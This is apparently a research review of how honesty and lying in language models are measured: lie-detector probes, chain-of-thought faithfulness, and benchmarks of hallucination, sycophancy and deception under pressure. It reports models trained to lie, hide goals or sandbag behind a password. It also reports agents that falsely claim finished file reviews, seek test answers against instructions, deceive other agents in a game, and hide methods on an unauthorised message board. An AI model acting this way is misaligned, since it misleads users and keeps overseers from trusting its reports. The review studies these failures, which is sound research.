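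A prompt can also change what the model represents as true. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. By contrast, when they told a model playing a MASK character that it could stop role-playing, it almost always identified itself as Gemini. If the first prompt changed the model's belief, "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake, even though it contradicts what the same model says in other conversations.

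Smith and colleagues treat a belief as something we attribute to a system because it helps predict what the system will do. This often works with animals because we have a fair idea of what they want. A hungry dog that ignores a full bowl probably doesn't know there is food in it. It is much less clear what a language model wants, if anything. In a plain conversation, its only actions are its words, so there may be nothing to settle which of two contradictory statements reflects its belief. For the models that Tian and Rizoiu trained on false capitals, neither a belief in Berlin nor a belief in Paris predicts all the answers.

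Shkolnikov suggests comparing falsehoods that would benefit the model with falsehoods that wouldn't. In a well-known test, a model playing a stock trader receives an inside tip, and its manager later asks whether it used the tip. Denying a trade that took place protects the gains, while admitting to one that never happened has no such benefit. A model that favours only the useful falsehood is more likely to be responding to the benefit of misleading someone than a model that favours both. In two families of open models, he found some behaviour that only looked deceptive, but also cases in which changing what the other party knew altered the model's preference for a false answer.

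Even with perfect labels, a probe can detect lies only if they have something in common inside the network. Smith and colleagues describe the extreme case of a program that looks up a stored reply to every possible question. Some of its replies could be lies by any outside standard, but no classifier could predict which ones from the way they are stored. A real network is not a lookup table, but experiments are needed to show whether it has a common mechanism for lying.

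### Asking a model about its own lies

In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) compared many methods on versions of Anthropic's Claude. They set up five situations in which a model often gives false answers, and in each they collected evidence that the model had the right information.

| Situation | What the model does | Evidence that it knows better |
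|---|---|---|
| MASK | States a falsehood that suits its assigned role | Answers correctly without the pressure |
| Harmful intent | Picks the wrong option when the user plans to misuse the answer | Picks the right option when the question is neutral |
| Password | Does mathematics badly unless the prompt contains a password | Solves the same problems with the password |
| Coded instruction | Obeys an instruction in cipher, then denies knowing of one | Follows new instructions in the same cipher |
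| Hidden goal | Exploits flaws in reward models, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and conceals this | Reveals the goal under some unusual prompts |

Anthropic had trained the models to behave this way in the last three situations. In the first two, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 3.7 as released. The methods had to generalise from data outside all the situations, because a developer who could label examples from them wouldn't need a lie detector.

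The models answered honestly 27% of the time on average. Fine-tuning them on honest replies to prompts that encourage deception raised this to 52%, and adding a prompt that asked for complete honesty raised it to 65%. Further training on unrelated data, such as code, clearly helped less, so the improvement didn't come only from overwriting the habit of lying. The model with a hidden goal improved least.

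Quoting a model's statement back to it and asking whether it was false worked surprisingly well for detecting lies, with an average AUROC of 0.82. Fine-tuning the model for honesty first raised this to 0.88. Truth probes did badly in early tests on two of the situations, so the researchers stopped working on them. Steering, which adds a pattern associated with honesty to the activations, gave an AUROC of only 0.54 for lie detection. These results come from a limited search, and the researchers warn against concluding that probes and steering are useless. In the harmful-intent situation, a detector built on a single feature for "correct multiple-choice answer" was right every time.

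Asking the models worked partly because they did not lie consistently. Anthropic had trained them to give false answers, but not to defend those answers when the same statement came up in another context. The labels are also open to doubt. When the researchers had the password model write the user's next message, the imagined user objected to 77% of the model's wrong solutions, but also to 40% of its correct ones. The model therefore had some information about its errors, but it is debatable whether it believed each wrong solution was wrong.

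### Lie detectors on larger models and trained liars

Cooney and colleagues wanted better evidence that models trained to lie believe something other than what they say. They fine-tuned 13 models, all based on Qwen 3.5 27B or Qwen 3.6 27B, to reason about a secret in their chain of thought and deny it in their answers. Some learned, for example, that the user is a woman. They used feminine endings when translating an English sentence about going to the bakery into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. In situations unlike the training data, the gender models based on Qwen 3.6 acted on the secret in 78% of cases, which suggests that they had learned more than a stock denial. Cooney and colleagues found little evidence of such beliefs in seven earlier families of models trained to lie.

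They then tested three detectors that don't read the chain of thought. The first is the probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The second is a new probe that reads the model's activations at its yes-or-no answer to "did you lie in the last message?" The third uses the model's responses to 50 unrelated questions, put to it after the suspicious answer, and checks the probabilities of "yes" and "no" for a pattern that suggests lying. The table compares lies the original models told when prompted to lie with lies the trained models told. All figures are medians.

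| Detector | Balanced accuracy (prompted → trained) | AUROC (prompted → trained) |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
| Probe on "did you lie?" | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 |

All three detectors did much worse on the trained liars. The probe on the answer still ranked a lie above an honest answer three times out of four, but its balanced accuracy was close to chance because, as with the bluffing models, a cutoff based on ordinary conversations didn't suit these models.

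To test whether fine-tuning had caused the poor results, the researchers gave the original models the secret in a prompt. The "did you lie?" probe then had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so fine-tuning probably caused the probe's decline. The other two detectors still did poorly, which suggests that they couldn't recognise this style of lying even before fine-tuning.

Cooney and colleagues found that, across 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, every detector tended to catch prompted lies better in more capable models. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), which used detectors during training, also reports an AUROC above 0.98 for every model tested. But Cooney and colleagues trained models of only one size to lie, so their trend may not extend to lies that a model has learned.

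Their tests are also unavoidably biased, because they cannot include lies that leave no trace. Researchers can verify that a model holds a secret belief only by detecting that belief somewhere. Cooney and colleagues conclude that detectors may be useful alongside other ways of auditing a model. They consider stronger claims, such as 95% confidence that a model does not believe it has a certain goal, well out of reach.

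### Whether written reasoning gives the real reasons

Reading a model's chain of thought seems an easier way to learn what the model represents, because anyone can do it. When Cooney and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 Pro the reasoning and answers of the models trained to lie, it judged them with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But to verify the models' beliefs, they had discarded outputs whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the secret, which favoured a judge that reads the reasoning. In Wang and colleagues' tests, adding the model's reasoning improved lie detection by only about two percentage points.

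A chain of thought is faithful if it reports what determined the answer. Training often rewards only the final output, so it doesn't guarantee faithfulness. Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that models' reasoning may not mention factors that influenced their answers. Smith and colleagues still think that explicit reasoning about deception is sound evidence in current models, because these models struggle to carry out complicated plans without writing them down. That could change if networks become able to do more in a single pass, learn to encode their reasoning, or reason without words. A detector tested only on lies that appear in the reasoning might miss lies that don't.

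Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Lie*, tested how well a model's reasoning predicts its decision. They gave models dilemmas in which being honest means losing something. In one, a manager praises someone for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake would cost the person praised a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The researchers took long chains of thought by Gemma 3 27B, cut off any part that revealed the decision, and asked Gemini 3 Flash to guess it. Half the chains had led to an honest recommendation and half to a deceptive one. Gemini identified about 97% of the honest ones but only about 53% of the deceptive ones.

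The reasoning was still informative. When Gemini predicted deception, it was right about 95% of the time, because it rarely suspected an honest chain of thought (0.53/(0.53 + 0.03) ≈ 0.95). When it predicted honesty, it was right only about two-thirds of the time. The reasoning can therefore provide strong evidence of deception but only weak evidence of honesty. In many of the deceptive cases, it gave a balanced list of pros and cons, then ended in a choice that the text didn't explain.

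Without reasoning, the models favoured the honest option in their recommendations about 80% of the time. They favoured it more often when they had to reason first, and the effect generally grew with the length of the reasoning. People, by contrast, tend to become less honest when they have time to deliberate.

Yuan and colleagues think deceptive answers are less stable than honest ones, so almost any disturbance tends to replace a deceptive answer with an honest one. They doubt that the models' answers changed because the reasoning contained good arguments. Rewording the dilemma, generating the answer again or adding random noise to the activations all changed deceptive recommendations more often than honest ones. The dilemmas on which reasoning helped also differed greatly between models, which would be surprising if certain dilemmas needed more thought.

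The experiment measured which option a model recommends to someone else, and people had decided in advance which option counted as honest. It didn't compare the model's own statements with what the model internally represents as true. A model could advise people to admit their mistakes and still give a false account of its own work.

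## Tests and incident reports of released models

The experiments on data and rewards mostly used small open models. To find out how often current assistants fail, researchers have to test the released versions or study how they behave in use. Most tests measure only accuracy. Measuring honesty also requires evidence of what the model represented as true when it answered, which is harder to get from a commercial model whose activations outsiders can't read.

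### Long answers, with and without web search

In early 2026, researchers in Switzerland and Germany released HalluHard, a benchmark that resembles ordinary use more than a list of trivia questions does. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, the benchmark has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions in each conversation.

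Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it, the best result of any system tested. Web search reduced GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate from 53.8% to 38.2%. Larger models generally hallucinated less, with rates of 85.1% for GPT-5-nano and 71.8% for GPT-5. Reasoning also helped, but additional reasoning did not always reduce the rate further, because the models then wrote longer answers with more claims that could be wrong.

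The researchers checked whether each cited source existed and whether it supported the claim. On the research questions, the error rates were:

| Model | The reference is wrong | The source does not support the content |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 without search | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

With search, Opus 4.5 made about four-fifths fewer reference errors and about two-thirds fewer content errors. Most of the remaining errors were claims attached to real sources that did not support them. This is probably because the model can copy a title from a search result but still has to read the source and report it correctly. Unsupported claims are also harder to spot than invented references, because a reader has to read the source rather than just check that it exists.

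Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first answer also reappeared later in the conversation. Hallucination rates rose with each turn. Programming was the exception, possibly because the questions became narrower as the conversation went on.

The 30% error rate is for subjects the designers chose for their difficulty, not for ordinary questions. GPT-5 Thinking with web search correctly answers 95.1% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA, and about 3% of that benchmark's reference answers may be wrong.

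Web search also makes tests harder to interpret. Jung (2026), in *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?*, describes a benchmark of about 9,100 questions taken from Cochrane reviews, which are expert summaries of medical evidence. An agent has to find the studies and reach its own conclusion. In the logs, agents searched for the Cochrane reviews despite instructions not to. An agent that finds the review can score well without weighing any evidence. Jung connects this to evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is taking a test and looks for the answers.

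### Invented names and obscure ones

A simple way to test whether a model admits ignorance is to ask about something that doesn't exist. In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026) made up 200 names of bacterial species, such as *Solispira lumina* and *Mycobacterium ferrum*. They asked 57 models released between 2023 and 2025 to rate their knowledge of each one. They told the models to answer "NA" if the species was not real, and counted any other rating as a hallucination.

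The models hallucinated in 33.6% of cases, but the rate ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for Llama-3.2-3B. GPT-5 hallucinated on 2.5% of the invented names and Grok 4 on 4%. Prompt wording mattered a lot for some weaker models. Llama-3-8B accepted 98% of the names with the shortest prompt and 74% with the longest.

GPT-5-nano had the lowest hallucination rate in this test but the highest rate in the GPT-5 family on HalluHard. One reason could be that it tends to answer "NA" whether or not a species is real. Münch and colleagues found that it and GPT-4 gave this answer for real species roughly twice as often as other models did. The tasks also differ, since a one-word rating of a model's own knowledge contains far fewer claims than a paragraph about case law.

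Invented names may also be unusually easy for models to recognise as unknown. HalluHard tested models with 350 short questions about fabricated things or obscure real ones, such as rarely cited papers and artworks in local galleries. The Decoder reports that models tended to abstain on the fabricated ones but hallucinated far more often on the obscure ones. This fits the evidence from Claude 3.5 Haiku that a familiar name can switch off the "can't answer" response even when the model lacks the fact. A low hallucination rate on invented species is therefore poor evidence that a model will admit it doesn't know Ruth Calder's birthday if her name appears in a few council reports.

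### Asking for a belief, then applying pressure

None of these tests shows whether a model's false statements contradict its beliefs. The MASK benchmark of Ren and colleagues takes a model's answer to a neutral question as its belief, then gives the model a reason to say something false in a separate conversation. It counts the model's second answer as a lie if it contradicts the first.

The MASK benchmark measures honesty separately from accuracy. For example, a model might say in a neutral conversation that Canberra is the capital of Australia. The tester then has it write publicity for a Sydney hotel whose owner wants to advertise "a stay in the nation's capital". If the model tells a guest that Sydney is the capital, MASK counts this as a lie. If the model had also named Sydney in the neutral conversation, MASK would count this as an inaccurate belief but not a lie. A model that learns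 more facts could therefore become more accurate without becoming more honest.

The method assumes that the model's neutral answer is sincere. A model that gave the same false answer with and without pressure would pass as honest, even if it represented something else as true. The pressure also makes the prompts look artificial, so some of the lies may be role-play, and a model that recognises the test might behave better than it would elsewhere. The scores measure how often a model lies under this kind of pressure, which users may rarely apply.

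### A user who will not be corrected

In real conversations, the pressure often comes from a user who is sincerely mistaken. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to simulate such a user for up to 25 turns. The simulated user defends a false claim with a new argument after each reply and never concedes. It can't see the tested model's reasoning. The test ends when the tested model asserts the false claim in its own voice, without qualification, which the paper calls a collapse.

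They used 100 questions that rest on a factual mistake and 100 requests for advice that rest on a stereotype. The table shows how often four commercial models had collapsed after five turns and after 25.

| Model | Factual mistake (5 → 25 turns) | Stereotype (5 → 25 turns) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% → 97% | 41% → 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% → 92% | 30% → 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% → 74% | 9% → 21% |
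| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% → 65% | 0% → 20% |

The factual figures include a few questions that the model got wrong before any pressure. Leaving these out changes little. GPT-5.6 Terra began with the right answer on 98 questions and abandoned it on 63. A five-turn test would have missed most of those failures.

Some of the collapses look like lies. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, and kept to this until the twelfth turn, when it agreed with the user. Its reasoning described this agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply contained none. Among the models whose reasoning Tang and colleagues could read, the reasoning still contained the right position in 50–89% of the collapses they analysed. In the rest, the model may have been persuaded,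 or its reasoning may not have reflected what it represented as true.

Claude Sonnet 5 judged the replies, including its own. A person checked 100 of its verdicts and agreed with 88. On the factual questions, the person disagreed with seven of 50. Even if all seven verdicts had wrongly marked a reply as a collapse, 18 of the 25 collapses in that sample would remain, so grading errors probably don't explain the high rates.

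The rates are still weak evidence of how often users meet this failure, since few people argue the same point 25 times. Tang and colleagues also found that a simulated user that adapted to the model's replies caused many more collapses than a prewritten script. Emotional appeals were the tactic most closely associated with the model weakening its position, which it did in 44.3% of the turns that used them. But the simulated user chose its own tactics, and may have turned to emotional appeals when the model was already wavering.

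### Why sycophancy scores disagree

In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) ran each conversation with and without the user's objection and measured the difference. They tested 11 commercial models in about 760,000 such replays, mostly on short moral stories. The user stated the opposite opinion in some runs and merely questioned the answer in others. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of remark added to the chance that the model changed its verdict.

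| Model | User states a fairly confident opposite opinion | User mildly questions the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | +38.1 | +4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 | +4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 | +21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | +15.2 |

Sonnet 4.6 was less sycophantic than Sonnet 5 when tested with opposite opinions but more sycophantic when tested with questions, so a developer who ran only one of these tests would choose a different model depending on which it was. Across ten models, the rankings under the two kinds of pressure were essentially unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.01. A single sycophancy score therefore depends heavily on what the simulated user says.

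The measured effect of an opposite opinion also depends on which questions the test includes. On most stories, a model gave the same verdict every time the researchers asked. On the ten stories where Sonnet 5's verdicts were most divided, an opposite opinion raised the chance of a changed verdict by 91.7 percentage points, compared with 25.5 points across all the stories. Someone with a difficult moral problem is more likely to ask a question like those ten.

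A changed answer isn't necessarily sycophantic. When Huang and Zhang used arithmetic problems, one model redid the calculation after an objection and corrected itself, while another abandoned right answers without showing any new work. A test that counts only changes would not distinguish between them. The moral stories have no agreed answer, so they can show that a model yields but not that it has become less accurate. Neither task shows whether the model still represents its original answer as right.

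### Advice about quarrels

Models are also sycophantic when users ask about their own behaviour. Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Science* that AI models affirmed the actions of people seeking personal advice 49% more often than other people did. If people approved of an action 40% of the time, a model would approve about 60% of the time. Fortune (2026) reports that the researchers tested 11 leading models with nearly 12,000 prompts. According to a summary on daily.dev, the models affirmed harmful or illegal behaviour 47% of the time.

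The researchers also found that participants who discussed a real conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more, as Cheng and colleagues (2025) had reported in the preprint.

This is strong evidence of excessive agreement but weaker evidence of dishonesty, because the study only compares a model's verdict with people's, and the model may represent the user as being in the right. One test would be to describe the same quarrel from the other person's side. If the model then supported that person, at least one of its verdicts would probably reflect who was asking. Even so, a one-sided account can change what a model represents as true, just as it can mislead a human adviser.

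Most tests start a new conversation with an anonymous user, so they may underestimate how agreeable models are in practice. MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* describes a study that collected people's everyday conversations with a model. Four of the five models tested became more agreeable when these conversations were included, and a short profile of the user stored in the model's memory had the largest effect.

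Tests of a model can also go out of date without any announcement, and a tester who can't tell whether the model has changed can't be sure the results still apply. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared how chatbots respond to a user with delusional ideas. In the chat interface, ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o and reinforced delusions less, though even the updated models still did so to a substantial extent. But when the researchers used the API, the same endpoint showed the opposite pattern of behaviour two months later.

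### Agents that report on their own work

An agent usually ends a long task with a report, which may be the user's only account of what it did. Smyth and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review a set of files and compared the agents' reports with the files they had opened. According to *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026), the agents skipped some files in most runs. In most of those runs, they falsely claimed a complete review or concealed the gap.

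This design gives better evidence than a trivia question because the agent's report can be checked against a log of what it did. If an agent opens 30 of 40 files and reports that it has read all 40, the report is false, and the list of opened files was available to the agent when it wrote the report. The agent may have lost track during a long task, so a false report is not always a lie. Asking it directly which files it opened, and checking the answer against the log, would help to distinguish a lie from a mistake.

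Some false reports appear only after a determined search. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes how Chowdhury and colleagues searched automatically for prompts that make open models misbehave. They found prompts that led Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to claim it had run code when it hadn't. In roughly a million attempts, they found no prompt that made it lash out at the user, and in about 920,000 they found none that made it recommend hard drugs.

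The paper then fine-tuned the same model on 500 examples of each behaviour, while limiting how many of its parameters could change. With a limit of 5%, the model readily learned to make false claims about running code (0.64 on the paper's measure of how far the training brought out a behaviour). It did not learn the other two behaviours at all. This suggests that the original model was already close to making such claims. Yet before the training, it had scored at most 1 out of 100 for this behaviour on 50 test prompts, so an ordinary test would have found almost nothing.

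Casey and colleagues studied how agents interact in a game where four agents choose between four rooms. Three rooms contain food, which is worth more to an agent alone in the room, and the fourth is a "death room" where an agent loses a point. Only one agent knows which room that is, and its instructions don't tell it to deceive anyone. It can get the highest score either by warning the others and agreeing on who goes where, or by keeping quiet.

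Across eight frontier models, the informed agent behaved deceptively in 73% of 392 games, under a broad definition of deception that includes staying silent. The rate was 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. Grok 4.6 most often withheld the information, while Claude Opus 5 proposed the death room to another agent in 90% of its games.

Only one game was categorised as a false statement about a room's safety or the agent's own knowledge, and three as offering to take the death room and then going elsewhere. Each game has only one category, so some games in which an agent lured another may also have included false statements. Even so, 73% is not a rate of lying as MASK defines it. Most of these agents exploited what the others didn't know, which may harm the agent that enters the room as much as a lie would.

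When all the players knew that one of them had been told which room was dangerous, deception fell sharply in six of the eight models. Telling the informed player that the room was permanently fatal changed the behaviour of only one model. The models may have responded more to the risk of discovery than to the harm they would cause, but players who know that someone is informed can also ask directly, which makes it harder to stay silent.

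A model's behaviour in a game may not predict its behaviour at work, because it might treat bluffing as part of the play. Casey and colleagues avoided assigning a deceptive role, but a "death room" has little in common with a file review. On an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, they reduced deception in the game to zero by steering the activations towards honesty, and to 6% with additional honesty training. Results from the game can't show whether either method would make agents' reports more honest.

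### Which weaknesses have faded

Many published failures concern models that few people still use. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) mentions a study of AI therapy that tested GPT-3 and Claude 3 Haiku, among others. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) measured how long such findings last. They repeated the original tests behind 50 widely cited claims about language models, using 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to each effect and compared the effect's size in September 2026 with the size first published.

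| Result by September 2026 | Number of claims | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | Miscounting letters, inventing references, abandoning right answers when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 | The reversal curse, invented names of software packages, hallucinations on specialised subjects |
| Persisting | 8 | Mostly preferences and judgments |
| Strengthened | 3 | Praise that follows the user's preference, AI judges favouring their own text, uneven random numbers |

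The expired claims had lasted about 16 months after publication on average, according to UA.News' *New AI models almost stop inventing academic references*, a summary of a report in *Nature*. The change is clearest in invented references. In 2023, other researchers found that 55% of the works cited by ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, did not exist. When Queen and Zou gave the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the models rarely invented a reference. Turner (2026), in a commentary also titled *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, describes the rate for the leading models as at or approaching zero.

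Queen and Zou call an effect "expired" when no more than a fifth of it remains, so a weakness that once affected 55% of references would expire at 11%. An expired effect can also remain strong in some models. The claims are not a random sample of weaknesses, since developers are likely to work hardest on the failures that receive the most attention.

The results on sycophancy are mixed, although some news reports concluded that it had grown. Six of the 11 claims about sycophancy and deception no longer held, including the claim that models abandon right answers when challenged. However, models' tendency to match their praise to the user's stated preference grew stronger. A model might now defend a correct date when asked "Are you sure?" but still praise a poem more because the user says they like it.

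The apparent conflict with SPINE probably comes from differences between the tests. Queen and Zou repeated published prompts, and the best-known studies of sycophancy used only one or a few challenges. Tang and colleagues adapted each challenge to the model's last reply, up to 24 times. Newer models may have learned to resist a short challenge but not a persistent user. Published prompts can also enter later training data, so tests that reuse them may overestimate the improvement. The study had not been peer reviewed when *Nature* reported on it.

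### Failures in use

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it, after users complained that the chatbot praised all their ideas, including harmful ones. According to Gubailovsky (2026) in the Russian magazine TechInsider, the company admitted that it had relied too heavily on users' immediate "like" and "dislike" ratings when training the update. This is consistent with the experiments in which raters preferred agreement. The incident also shows that a developer can test a model and still release one that is noticeably sycophantic.

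OpenAI has since described a way to find such failures in its own records (Sheahan, 2026, *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*). It used reasoning models to search past ChatGPT conversations, from users whose settings allowed it, for signs that the user's mood was getting worse. Conversations with these signs were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's published rules for its models. The reasoning models then tried to identify what had gone wrong.

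In one conversation, a user who had felt a strong earthquake asked where its epicentre was. The assistant described a different earthquake from out-of-date sources and, when questioned, repeatedly and wrongly insisted that there was no evidence of a recent one nearby. In another, the assistant promised to work on a task in the background and gave delivery times. The user waited for hours before the assistant admitted that it couldn't do the work.

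The second case looks more like a lie, but the conversation alone isn't enough to tell. The assistant's later admission shows that it could describe its abilities correctly, but not that the model represented their limits when it made the promise. The reasoning model that flagged the case inferred the falsehood from the contradiction between the two statements.

Sheahan reports that GPT-5 made fewer untrue statements than GPT-4o in these conversations, and that GPT-5.1 improved on GPT-5 in honesty and correctness. OpenAI's own models made these comparisons of its products, and she gives no overall rate of false statements. The method also tends to miss successful deception, because a user who believes a false answer has no reason to become upset. However, the reasoning models did find some problems that users seemed not to have noticed.

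Incidents can involve agents as well as chatbots. Casey and colleagues cite a 2026 investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into about 1,200 agents that had coordinated on an unauthorised message board. Some of the agents tested ways to hide how they had obtained their solutions. Such concealment is more informative than a single false sentence because it suggests that the agents' behaviour took account of what an observer would see. But the investigation covered only one group of agents, so it does not show how many others completed similar tasks and reported them accurately.

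Invented references are one of the few failures for which researchers can count both the errors and the total. *How Common Are Hallucinated Citations In Academic Papers?* (2026) reports an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and estimates that 146,932 hallucinated references appeared in 2025. That is more than 0.13% of that year's references, because the 111 million also include other years. The number rose sharply after language models became widely used.

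This increase can happen even though the newest models almost never invent references. Maxim Topaz, a medical AI researcher quoted by UA.News, thinks the cause is probably wider use of language models, including older ones. If ten times as many authors use a model that invents references a fifth as often, the number of invented references still doubles. The audit also counts only the invented references that authors left in their posted papers, so the models must have produced more.
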